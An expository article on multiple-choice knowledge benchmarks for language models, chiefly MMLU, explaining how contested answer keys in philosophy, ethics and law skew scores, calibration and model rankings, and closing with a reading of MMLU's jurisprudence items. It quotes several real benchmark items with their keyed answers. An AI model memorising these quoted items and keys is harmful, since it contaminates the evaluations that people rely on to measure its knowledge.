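# Multiple-Choice Questions with Contested Answers in Tests of AI Knowledge

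## How multiple-choice benchmarks score knowledge, and what makes an answer interpretive

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to an AI model to measure how much it knows. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use multiple-choice questions because a simple program can mark them. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. By their count, multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

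Multiple-choice tests are scored on the assumption that each question has one right answer and that people who know the subject will agree on it. Hardly anyone notices this assumption in arithmetic or anatomy, but it sometimes fails in philosophy, ethics and legal theory. An expert may know the text, theory or case thoroughly and still reject the official answer because she interprets the material differently from whoever wrote the test. A model that gives the expert's answer loses a mark, and its score doesn't show why.

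### From a choice to a percentage

Test designers call a question and its answer options an item. The stem is the part that asks the question, the key is the option that the test scores as correct, and the distractors are the options that it scores as wrong. In the item "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) spleen (D) kidney", the key is B. AI researchers, including Balepur and colleagues, often call the key the "gold answer".

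In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave each model a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions as examples, the new question, and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. This method records A as the choice whether the model gives A 40% and B 35% or gives A 99%.

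Current models usually reason in writing before they answer. On *MMLU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, the model is prompted to finish with "The answer is (X)". A program then searches the output for that phrase and compares the letter with the key. The program doesn't grade the reasoning, so a model that makes an excellent case for C still scores zero on the item if the key is B.

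Accuracy is the number of items on which the model's choice matches the answer key, divided by the total number of items. Blind guessing scores about 25% with four options and 10% with ten. A benchmark that covers several subjects can either pool all the items or average the subject scores, and the results can differ a lot. If a model gets 90 of 100 items right in one subject and 450 of 900 in another, pooling the items gives 540 out of 1,000, or 54%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues report a weighted average, whereas Vals AI averages the subject scores, which gives each item in a smaller subject more weight.

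Either way, the figure records how often a model agrees with the key. It measures knowledge only so far as the key is right.

### MMLU and its ceiling

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which became one of the most widely used tests of this type. It has 15,908 four-option items in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions, with at least 100 test items in each. Undergraduate and graduate students gathered the items by hand from free online sources: practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination, exercises for undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books.

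That origin matters for the humanities subjects. A student who has just read a textbook chapter knows whose account of natural law a quiz question at the end refers to. A benchmark uses the same question and answer key without the chapter that showed which account was meant.

Disputed answers are most likely in four of the humanities subjects. Philosophy covers topics such as scepticism and Peter Singer's argument that failing to help the distant poor is like letting a child drown. Jurisprudence, the theory of what law is, covers natural law (roughly, the view that law must conform to morality), legal positivism (the view that social facts determine what counts as law, whatever its merits) and legal realism. The moral disputes subject includes freedom of speech, addiction and the death penalty. Professional law tests torts, contracts, crime, property and evidence in the style of the American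 bar examination.

In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, against 34.5% for online crowd workers without special training. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real examinees where that figure was available and educated guesses elsewhere. Models passed that level by the end of 2024. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the leading models now routinely exceed 90%, and MMLU can no longer distinguish between them.

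The newest scores come from tests derived from MMLU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Global MMLU, which extends the test to 42 languages. The same model scored 92.38% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options per item. Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the fifteen leading models scored between 87% and about 91% on MMLU-Pro. Vals AI no longer runs MMLU-Pro on new models because the scores have saturated, meaning they are too high and too close together to tell models apart.

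A model that scores 91.8% on MMLU disagrees with the key on roughly 1,150 of the 14,079 test items. A few hundred doubtful keys would matter a great deal among those, but they would hardly have changed anyone's view of GPT-3, which missed about 7,900. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the items contain an error of some kind, so the real ceiling is below 100%.

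### Four kinds of interpretive item

Some of the doubtful keys are plain mistakes. Others belong to interpretive items, where the correct option depends on a reading or judgement that informed experts disagree about. Such an item has a contested key, which a competent expert could reject for reasons other than ignorance or carelessness. Experts can come to disagree in at least four ways, each illustrated by an invented item.

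1. They read a thinker or a text differently. "What does Hume's passage on 'is' and 'ought' establish?" One option might be that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone, and another that earlier moralists had failed to explain the step. Hume scholars have defended both.
2. They rank arguments differently. "Which is the strongest objection to utilitarianism?" Perhaps it asks too much of people, or ignores fairness, or requires a measurement of happiness that nobody can make. All of these are serious objections, and the key records somebody's ranking of them.
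3. They hold different moral or political views, and the item asks for one outright. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" People who know every argument on the subject still disagree.
4. They assume different legal systems or theories, because the stem names none. "A man watches a stranger drown in a shallow pond and does nothing. Has he committed a crime?" In Germany he probably has. In most American states he probably has not.

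A question can leave out the theory its answer depends on, just as it can leave out the legal system. A legal positivist would answer yes to "Is a wicked statute still law?", while many natural lawyers would answer no.

Writers can settle some of these disputes by anchoring the item, which means naming the author, text, jurisdiction or survey by which to judge the answer. Adding "in Germany" to the pond question mostly settles it. Adding "according to Hume" doesn't settle the question about "is" and "ought", because scholars disagree about what Hume meant; the stem would have to name an interpreter. A survey can anchor the question about meat ("According to this poll, do most Americans think it wrong to eat meat?"), but the item then asks what Americans believe instead of whether eating meat is wrong.

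Ranking questions follow the established best-answer format, in which several options may be partly right and the test-taker must pick the best. This works when people share a measure of "best". In one of MMLU's physics items, the test-taker must choose which of four voltages is "most nearly equal" to the potential at the junction of two wires, and anyone who can do the calculation can find the closest. There is no such measure for the strength of objections to utilitarianism. Balepur and colleagues argue that a single correct answer suits subjective questions badly. They cite a question from Palta and colleagues about how Ash will feel after redeeming themselves by retaking a test they had failed. The keyed answer is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible.

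Interpretive questions also appear well outside philosophy. Hendrycks and colleagues print a sample prehistory question about what researchers "now believe" was the chief cause of the decline of the Maya. The options include both ecological degradation and endless wars. Picking the chief cause means ranking causes, and the question doesn't specify when "now" is. A clinical question is about how many times to try inserting a cannula before passing the job to a senior colleague. The options run from one to four, and the right one surely depends on whose guidelines apply.

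### Faults that look similar

An answer key can be wrong without being contested in this sense. Sometimes the source of a question gives B as the answer but the benchmark lists C. Gema and colleagues found this kind of error in MMLU. Nobody who checks the source has any reason to defend such a key.

Garbled wording is more misleading. One MMLU econometrics item refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in the item, and elsewhere faulty text processing has split single options in two. Experts may well give different answers to such items, which can look like a real dispute even though the disagreement goes away when they see the original page.

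Facts also go out of date. The answer 28 to "How many member states does the European Union have?" was correct until the United Kingdom left in January 2020. Including a date in the stem prevents this problem, as in an MMLU item on childhood vaccination that begins "As of 2017".

Other items are merely hard. One in MMLU concerns a cancer that affects 1 in 400 people and is caused by a fully recessive gene variant, so only people with two copies develop it. Test-takers must find the share of the population that carries the variant but is not expected to develop the cancer. If *q* is the frequency of the variant, then *q*² = 1/400 and *q* = 1/20. The other variant has frequency 19/20, so the share of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400. Most people could not work this out, but those who can all get the same answer, which makes the item a good test of genetics.

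A rough way to tell these cases apart is to give several competent experts the source, plenty of time and one another's arguments, and see whether they still disagree. The categories overlap somewhat. The pond question could also count as poorly worded, because the stem leaves out something the reader needs. Gema and colleagues treat missing context in roughly this way. They observe that MMLU's professional law items are based on American law without specifying it, and they call unspecified context an especially hard error to catch.

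Their scheme has five types of error: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct answer, several correct answers, and a wrong answer key. It has no type for an item on which careful reviewers disagree. A reviewer with firm opinions about Hume would presumably mark the question on "is" and "ought" as sound or as wrongly keyed, depending on those opinions.

### Contested subjects with uncontested answers

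An item's topic is a poor guide to whether its key is contested. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal theorist, held that law consists of a sovereign's commands, backed by the threat of punishment. Legal theorists of every school, including those who think the theory hopeless, will accept that as the answer to "What did Austin hold law to be?", but they don't agree on an answer to "Was Austin right?"

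Several of MMLU's sample items are of the safe type. The philosophy sample asks what the right action produces the most of, according to G. E. Moore's "ideal utilitarianism", and offers pleasure, happiness, good and virtue as options. The answer is good, and a reader who rejects utilitarianism can still give it. Even the sample from the moral disputes subject asks only what the philosopher Kamm argues in response to Sandel on human enhancement, which a reader can check in Kamm's work. Questions like these can still become interpretive when the thinker is unclear on the point, as with Hume, but the risk is small for a central and well-documented doctrine.

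MMLU's moral scenarios are harder to classify. One asks whether the narrator does something "clearly morally wrong" by driving very fast on a racetrack, and then by driving very fast in the suburbs. This appears to be a moral question, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe such items as predicting widespread moral intuitions, which makes the answer a fact about people. Both readings give the same answer for speeding in the suburbs, but they would not for abortion.

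### Two senses of "unreliable"

Critics who call a benchmark unreliable may mean that its scores are unstable, or that they do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Measurement specialists use "reliability" only in the first sense, to mean the degree to which repeated or equivalent testing would produce the same score. Stanford HAI puts the sensitivity of MMLU scores to changes in the prompt at around 4–5%, compared with an estimated 2% for MMLU-Pro, which makes MMLU less reliable in that respect.

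Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The conclusion is normally about a construct, the ability or knowledge that the test's makers want to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The ranking from one widely reported test of social bias was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A developer could get the same score on that test every week and still learn less about bias than its name suggests.

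Contested keys raise the same worry. Suppose every key in an ethics test comes from one textbook by a committed utilitarian, and a model that has learned the book's content scores 95% on each run. The score is perfectly reliable, and it is good evidence that the model knows the book. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons well about ethics, and it gets weaker the more keys a competent philosopher of another school would reject.

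## Measurement theory: what a contested key does to a score

Contested keys can lower a model's score, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a share *c* of a test's items have contested keys and the rest are sound. A model knows the answers to a share *k* of the sound items. On a contested item, it knows the material but must choose between options that experts defend, and it picks the keyed one with probability *a*.

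The sound items make up 1 − *c* of the test, so they contribute (1 − *c*)*k* to the score. The contested items contribute *ca*. Together:

expected score = (1 − *c*)*k* + *ca*

Here *k* stands for the model's knowledge and *a* for how often its interpretation of the material happens to match the item author's. The formula leaves out lucky guesses. On a four-option test, blind guessing on the sound items the model can't answer from knowledge would add (1 − *c*)(1 − *k*)/4 to its score. This addition is largest for weak models and zero for a model with *k* = 1.

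*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reproduces an extreme case, an MMLU item on logical fallacies in which options C and D are two names for the same fallacy but the key accepts only one. Even a model that knows the subject perfectly can only guess between them, so *a* is 0.5. That item is defective, but the arithmetic is the same when two options rest on different respectable readings of Hume.

### Three experts with the same knowledge

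A hypothetical test has 108 items, about as many as MMLU's smaller subjects, and 15 of them are contested between two defensible options. Three experts, Ames, Boyd and Cole, know everything the test covers, so *k* is 1 and each gets all 93 sound items right.

Ames finds both readings equally good and picks the keyed one half the time. This adds 7.5 marks on average, for a total of 100.5 out of 108, or 93.1%. The number of marks added varies like the number of heads in 15 coin tosses, so its standard deviation is √(15 × ½ × ½), or about 1.9 items (1.8 percentage points). Boyd always shares the author's reading and scores 100%, while Cole never does and scores 93 out of 108, or 86.1%.

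The 13.9-point gap between Boyd's and Cole's scores is *c*, the contested share of the test, but anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that Boyd knows far more than Cole.

Even two experts like Ames, with no leaning, would tie only about 14% of the time. Otherwise, one would score higher by luck.

Contested keys can also make the less knowledgeable of two models score higher. Suppose a test has 93 sound items and 15 contested ones. One model answers 91 of the sound items correctly and matches the key on 4 of the contested ones, so it scores 88.0%. Another answers only 87 of the sound items correctly but matches the key on 11 of the contested ones, so it scores 90.7%. In general, the difference between two scores is (1 − *c*)(*k*₁ − *k*₂) + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₂), where *c* is the share of items that are contested, *k* is a model's accuracy on the sound items, and *a* is its rate of agreement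 with the key on the contested ones. Readers can't separate the two terms using only the published totals.

### Why repetition doesn't help

Ames's luck is noise. If Ames took the test a hundred times, the average score would be close to 93.1%. Cole would score 86.1% every time, so Cole's loss is a bias, meaning an error in the same direction each time.

Language models are usually more like Boyd and Cole than like Ames. A model's leanings come from its training and don't change between runs. MMLU's original scoring counts only the most likely letter, so even a 51–49 split between two readings produces the same answer every time. Sampling the model's written answers brings back some variation, but only where the model is close to undecided.

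A longer test doesn't remove the bias either. If the test had 10,800 items, 1,500 of them contested, the standard deviation of Ames's score would shrink from 1.8 points to about 0.2, but Boyd and Cole would still be 13.9 points apart.

The 15 readings may not be independent. If all 15 items depend on whether a passage supports legal positivism, an expert's general view of positivism might determine every reading, as if by a single coin toss. The average over many such experts would still be 93.1%, but the standard deviation would be 6.9 points.

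Purely random mistakes in a key, by contrast, shrink the gap between two models' expected scores. Suppose each item has two options and a clerk has accidentally reversed a share ε of the keys. A model with true accuracy *p* scores a mark when it is right and the key is intact, or when it is wrong and the key is reversed. Its expected score is *p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε, or ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. With 5% of the keys reversed, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 9, and the better model still leads on average. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that accept images, derives the same factor of 1 − 2ε for a different gap. It adds that errors that depend on the score could make the gap larger. Contested keys can also widen a gap when they all favour one author's school of thought.

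*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a hand inspection of suspect items that found some with no stable best answer, including some whose answer depends on a convention. According to the paper, such items may be good enough for training a model, because the noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test items, because the benchmark ranks models as if every label were correct.

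Statistical tests don't catch this problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats two top models as indistinguishable, at the usual 95% level, if the gap between their scores is at most 1.96 times its standard error. For Boyd and Cole, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, so any gap above about 6.5 points counts as a real difference. Their gap is more than twice that. Luck didn't cause it, but it reflects a difference in interpretation, which the test can't detect. Such tests are also uncommon, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

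### Construct-irrelevant variance

Measurement specialists call this kind of difference construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from something other than what the test is meant to measure. All of the variation between the scores of Ames, Boyd and Cole is of this kind, because they know exactly the same things.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a clear example from a test of simple deduction. A typical item states that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, along with similar facts about other animals, and asks what one of the named animals fears. The researchers grouped 1,000 items according to which models got them right. The groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly, though they should have had nothing to do with particular animals if the test measured deduction alone. One group consisted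 entirely of items whose correct answer was "sheep", another almost entirely of "wolf" items, and the third mostly of "mouse" and "cat" items. Some of the models' success apparently came from a tendency to name certain animals. A tendency to choose utilitarian options would affect an ethics test in much the same way.

The format of a test can have a similar effect. Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, benchmarks that shared design features such as the scoring format ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

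Contested keys need not make a test look unreliable. Suppose half of a group of equally knowledgeable models read everything as Boyd does and the other half as Cole does. If a researcher split the contested items into two sets, each set would rank the models identically. Specialists often take such agreement between parts of a test as a sign of reliability, so the contested keys would make the test look more reliable. A researcher using a simple statistical model such as the Rasch model, which explains every answer by a single ability and the item's difficulty, could easily mistake a shared school of thought for that ability.

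Whether a difference is irrelevant depends on what the test claims to measure. If a teacher is testing whether students understood a particular textbook, agreement with its author is the construct, and Boyd deserves the higher mark.

A defender of a general philosophy test could use some of this argument. Part of knowing a field is knowing which interpretation most of its specialists accept, and a good student can often tell which answer an examiner expects. This seems right for an item where nine in ten specialists accept the keyed interpretation. For such an item, *a* partly measures knowledge, and the simple formula exaggerates the harm. The argument gets weaker as opinion becomes more evenly divided, and when only five in ten accept the keyed interpretation, someone who knows the field knows only that specialists are split.

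### Near the ceiling

Contested keys distort the scores of the best models most. The next table uses the same 108-item test and assumes that the model, like Ames, matches the key on half of the contested items. Only the model's knowledge of the 93 sound items varies.

| Share of sound items known | Marks lost through ignorance | Marks lost on contested items | Score | Contested items' share of lost marks |
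|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5 | 7.5 | 50.0% | 14% |
| 70% | 27.9 | 7.5 | 67.2% | 21% |
| 90% | 9.3 | 7.5 | 84.4% | 45% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 7.5 | 92.2% | 89% |

Contested items have little effect on the weakest model's score, but they account for almost all the answers the strongest model has marked wrong. Once several models know all the sound items, (1 − *c*)*k* is the same for each, so only *ca* can separate them and their ranking measures agreement with the author. If ten such models each chose between the readings at random, the highest and lowest scores would typically be more than five points apart.

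Leading models often have scores that are close together. The top three entries on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard, which covers 198 graduate-level science questions, score 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. One percentage point on that test is about two questions, so two contested keys could decide which model ranks first.

Physics offers some of the best evidence that errors are concentrated on faulty items. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, drawn from three public-source benchmarks. The benchmark or the grading was at fault in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in only four. In many of the 148, a grading program had rejected a correct formula written in a different form, which is not a problem of interpretation. But in 18 of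 the 22 cases from UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, the question or reference answer was itself defective. The physicists counted ambiguity and missing assumptions as defects.

Some of the remaining errors are real failures by the models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks. On most of them, bad questions and wrong labels explained more than half of the models' failures, but other failures remained after the cleaning. For example, one question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen because there was no spoon, and found that "it got full of ink". Asked what "it" was, several leading models of the time failed to say the coffee. *MMGist* (2026) gives a lower figure for tests that use images. Manual checks found defects in 27.8% of the 695 items that none of twelve models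 solved.

The pile-up gets worse when test builders look for harder questions by keeping only those that current models fail. As the last column of the table shows, keeping the items failed by the model that knows 90% of the sound ones would raise the contested share from 14% to about 45%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on photographs that people had carefully relabelled. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the whole set, but 61% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers missed. A wrong label isn't the same as a contested one, but Guo also studied disputed answers to questions about images, where fewer than half of ten annotators had given the official answer. These became more common among the questions that models failed, at close to the predicted rate. In another set, which people had written to trip models up, Guo expected more disputed answers than in an ordinary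 set but found fewer, so the effect isn't universal.

When keys are doubtful, a score can be too high. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker has finished talking, puts the accuracy of its labels at 97.1% and notes that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. On the 108-item test, Ames would get 107 or more right only about once in 2,000 attempts, so a model that does so regularly either shares the author's views or has seen the key.

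The limit can be much lower for more subjective material. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, is irreducible because people label the same text differently.

### What happens to confidence

Some benchmarks also collect a model's confidence in its answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

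When a contested item has two equally good readings, an expert should put a probability of 0.5 on each of the two matching options. A common penalty is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the keyed option, which is 0.25 for the expert. A student who has ruled out the other options but has no idea how to choose between these two also puts 0.5 on each and gets the same penalty. A model that has memorised the key puts 1 on the keyed option and gets a penalty of 0, so it scores better than the expert even if it doesn't understand the item.

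A contested key can do less harm to calibration. If the undecided model's final choices match the key half the time, its 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it always chooses the answer the author rejected, it scores 0% at 50% confidence and looks badly overconfident. The problem is worse for an expert who reads "How sure are you?" as "Is your answer defensible?" and says 95%, because about half of those answers would be marked wrong. Training a model to do better on such items would teach it to predict the author's opinions.

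Correcting bad keys improves measured calibration. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. On the items whose question or answer the experts revised, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28, where zero is perfect. Other models improved in the same way. Much of the improvement in calibration follows directly from the higher accuracy, since a confident model looks better calibrated when more of its answers are marked correct.

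The experts revised only items in fields such as mathematics and chemistry, where they could check an answer objectively, and put unresolved disagreements in a separate pool of 689 uncertain items. The improvement is therefore evidence about mistaken keys rather than contested ones. Contested keys should distort calibration less, because some models will interpret the question as its author did.

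### "Every model faces the same questions"

Developers can reply that a few bad items don't matter when every model has to answer them. For rankings, this is correct if all the models have the same *a*. Each model then gains the same *ca* from the contested items, and the model with the higher *k* stays ahead, though its lead shrinks a little. On the 108-item test, a 10-point lead becomes 8.6 points.

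The clearest case is an item that every model gets "wrong", so each loses one mark. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU items to twelve models. On 69 items, all twelve chose the same option against the key, and the key was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could resolve. Those 63 keys lowered every model's score by more than a percentage point but did not change the models' ranking.

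The same study also shows the limits of the reply. An earlier expert review had corrected the keys to 85 of the questions, and on 51 of these the twelve models did not all choose the same answer. Any model that picked the faulty key on one of those 51 questions gained a mark over the models that didn't.

A comparison between models holds even if they read contested questions differently, as long as their readings are unrelated to which models the researcher is comparing and the lead is large. If two equally knowledgeable models chose between the readings independently and at random, the difference between their scores on the 108-item test would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a lead of 10 would be fairly safe. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared two ways of getting an answer from reasoning that had been cut short, and removing 140 questions flagged as suspect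 changed the average gap between them only from 4.1 to 4.4 points.

Models do share many tendencies in how they answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found, on a test with images, that when two models were both wrong by the key, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. This supports the reply, but models still disagree on many items. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA can still differ greatly in their answers to individual questions.

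The reply fails when the differences depend on which model is being tested. One developer's training data may contain more of the textbooks that the author used, or another's may contain the test itself. Zhai and colleagues warn that flawed items concentrated in particular subjects can favour some model families over others. Grading faults can also favour some models. On one of the physics benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first after Ansari and colleagues corrected the grading and dropped flawed questions. Selection adds to the problem, because a developer who tries several versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer will tend to keep one that agrees with the author, especially when the versions know about the same amount.

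People use scores for more than ranking models. They also ask whether a model has passed 90%, whether it is weaker in ethics than in chemistry, and whether it has overtaken human experts. Giving every model the same questions doesn't help with any of these. On the 108-item test, a model that scores 97% appears to have beaten Ames, who averages 93.1% despite having no gaps in knowledge.

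## A close reading of MMLU's jurisprudence questions

The arithmetic of contested keys depends on *c*, the share of a test's questions that are contested, and the only way to find *c* for a real test is to read the questions. MMLU's jurisprudence subset, with 108 test questions, is short enough to read in full. The questions are mostly about theories of law that philosophers still argue over. About a third of the questions ask for the option that is best, strongest, most accurate or least consistent with something.

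### Choosing the strongest argument

Six of the questions ask the test-taker to judge how strong an argument is, using the words "compelling", "powerful", "persuasive" or "strongest". This wording doesn't always cause trouble. One of the six asks for H. L. A. Hart's most powerful refutation of Lord Devlin. Hart was the leading English legal positivist of the twentieth century, and Devlin was a judge who held that society may use the criminal law to protect its shared morality. The keyed answer is that society has no right to do this, which contradicts Devlin without refuting him. Hart's own case was largely that Devlin had no evidence that private immorality makes societies fall apart. But anyone who knows the debate will choose the keyed answer, because the other options are clearly wrong (one is that homosexual acts cause public outrage). A question about why Hart was unfair to the American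 legal realists, who studied what courts actually do, causes no trouble for the same reason.

The other four are harder to defend.

**Llewellyn's two styles.** Karl Llewellyn, a leading American realist, distinguished two styles of judicial reasoning in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). A court working in the Grand Style tests precedents against good sense and policy, and reshapes them where necessary. A court working in the Formal Style presents its decision as a deduction from existing rules and leaves policy to the legislature. The MMLU question, which also appears in Oxford University Press's *Legal realism* quiz, asks for the "most compelling" criticism of this distinction. The options are that the two forms of reasoning do not differ (A), that judges should interpret the law and not make it (B), that it is misleading to "pigeon-hole" judges in this way (C, the keyed answer), and that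 judicial reasoning is always formal (D).

Llewellyn has a reply to C, since he was mainly describing how courts in general worked in a given period. A historian can say that American courts of the 1880s leaned towards deduction without classifying any individual judge. A more thorough sceptic would prefer A, because common law judges always have some leeway in how they use precedent, so a Formal Style court may be doing just what a Grand Style court does, with less awareness or candour. B would appeal to someone who thinks that only elected legislatures should make law, but it is an objection to the Grand Style rather than to the distinction between the two styles.

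Published critics had other worries. *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* (2022) cites a 1961 article on "the creative role of the judge" by David Trubek and Charles Clark, who by then had been a federal appeals judge for about 22 years. It also cites an article by Patrick Rohan whose title raises the possibility that Llewellyn's theory amounts to subjectivism. None of the four options mentions subjectivism, so an expert who considers it the main problem has to rank three or four objections she finds less important.

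Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus" judges an act by adding up the pleasures and pains it produces, taking account of factors such as their intensity, duration and certainty. One MMLU question asks for the "most powerful refutation" of this calculus, and the answer key gives B, that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act. Bentham anticipated this objection in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he says he does not expect people to go through the whole procedure before every moral judgement, only to keep it in view. His defenders can add that a rough estimate is often good enough, as it is in business.

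Someone who thinks distribution is the deeper problem might choose D, that utilitarianism ignores differences in social background. The calculus adds everyone's pleasures into one total, which can go up while the poorest people become poorer. D states this objection clumsily, and Bentham did discuss how rank and education affect people's sensitivity to pleasure and pain. B is probably still the better answer, though "refutation" seems too strong a word for either.

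**Fair play and the duty to obey.** According to the "fair play" argument, which Hart and John Rawls developed, people who benefit from others' obedience to the law owe them obedience in return. The test-taker must pick the most persuasive argument against this, and the key is B: "The legal system is, in fact, unfair." Whether B is true depends on the legal system. It was true of South Africa under apartheid, but many people would deny that it is true of Norway. Even where B is true, it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because Rawls applied the principle only to reasonably just schemes, so his argument doesn't cover an unfair legal system.

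Option A, that fairness is a relative term, at least applies to every legal system, and a philosopher who doubts that any neutral standard of fairness exists could prefer it. The list omits the best-known objection in the literature, Robert Nozick's 1974 argument that people can't put others under an obligation by giving them benefits they never asked for. His example was a neighbourhood that sets up an entertaining public address system and then expects every resident to take a turn running it.

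**Relativism and human rights.** The last of the four questions asks for the strongest argument against "ethical relativism's hostility to human rights". The options are utilitarianism, communitarianism, cognitivism and positivism, and the keyed answer is cognitivism. In its usual sense, cognitivism is the view that moral judgements can be true or false. Many relativists are cognitivists in this sense, because they hold that "Slavery is wrong" is true in some societies and false in others. The keyed answer makes sense if "cognitivism" means that people can discover moral truths that hold everywhere, and a textbook may well use the word that way.

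A philosopher who uses the term in its usual sense has reason to consider a different answer. Utilitarianism applies one standard to all societies, and John Stuart Mill used it to justify individual rights. It is an awkward fit, though, because Bentham despised the idea of natural rights. Another of the 108 questions quotes his remark that a natural right is "a son that never had a father".

### Rival readings of a thinker or an event

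Disagreement can also arise over questions that don't involve ranking arguments. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a victim unless the victim hands over his money. If the victim pays, we would say he was "obliged" to, but Hart thinks it would be a mistake to say he "had an obligation". One of MMLU's questions is about the purpose of this distinction. The keyed answer, D, is that the distinction "illuminates the concept of a rule". Option A is that it shows the difference between a rule's internal and external aspects. The internal aspect is the attitude of people who accept the rule as a standard, and the external aspect is what an observer can record of their behaviour.

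D has a decent case. No social rule requires the victim to pay, and Hart goes on to argue that obligations depend on such rules, so the distinction leads his readers to the idea of a rule. But Hart is using rules to explain obligation at this point, and D has this roughly backwards. A's supporters can say that an observer needs only the threat and the victim's fear to report that he was obliged, whereas people who say "He has an obligation" normally accept a rule. Hart also discusses the internal and external points of view in the same chapter. However, being obliged can't be an aspect of a rule if no rule is involved, which is a problem for A. Hart scholars could reasonably choose either answer.

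The same material can make a good question. Another of the 108 questions asks what Hart's analysis distinguishes between, and "Being obliged and having an obligation" is the only option that names one of his distinctions.

History causes a similar problem in a question about what "contributed significantly" to the revival of natural law in the twentieth century. The keyed answer is the international recognition of human rights after the Second World War. The rise of fascism is another option, and nothing in the wording rules it out. Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, was responding to Nazi rule when he argued in 1946 that an extremely unjust statute is not valid law. A historian could trace the revival to fascism and treat the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as one of its results. Someone who prefers the keyed answer could reply that fascism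 only provided the occasion, while the declarations gave natural law a lasting place in public life, but the question only asks what contributed significantly, and both factors surely did.

MMLU contains this question twice, with slightly different wording, so an expert who picks fascism both times loses 1.9 percentage points for one opinion about history.

Another question asks which option best represents the view of Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, on the function of punishment: deterrence, rehabilitation, vengeance or desert. The keyed answer is vengeance. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), Durkheim does argue that modern punishment is still partly an act of vengeance, but there he is describing what punishment is. He thinks its function is to hold society together by reaffirming the beliefs that the crime offended, and no option mentions this. Desert has some support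 too, because Durkheim observes that people think it just for the guilty to suffer and that they match the penalty to the crime. Vengeance is a reasonable guess at what the examiner wanted, though knowing the book well might make a test-taker less confident of it.

In a final example, test-takers must find the statement least consistent with the view that judges in an unjust legal system ought to resign. The answer key gives D, that judges don't make the law and so aren't responsible for applying it. Option C is that a less moral judge may replace a moral one who resigns. D removes a reason to resign, since it means judges aren't to blame, and C is a direct reason to stay. Neither seems clearly less consistent with the view than the other.

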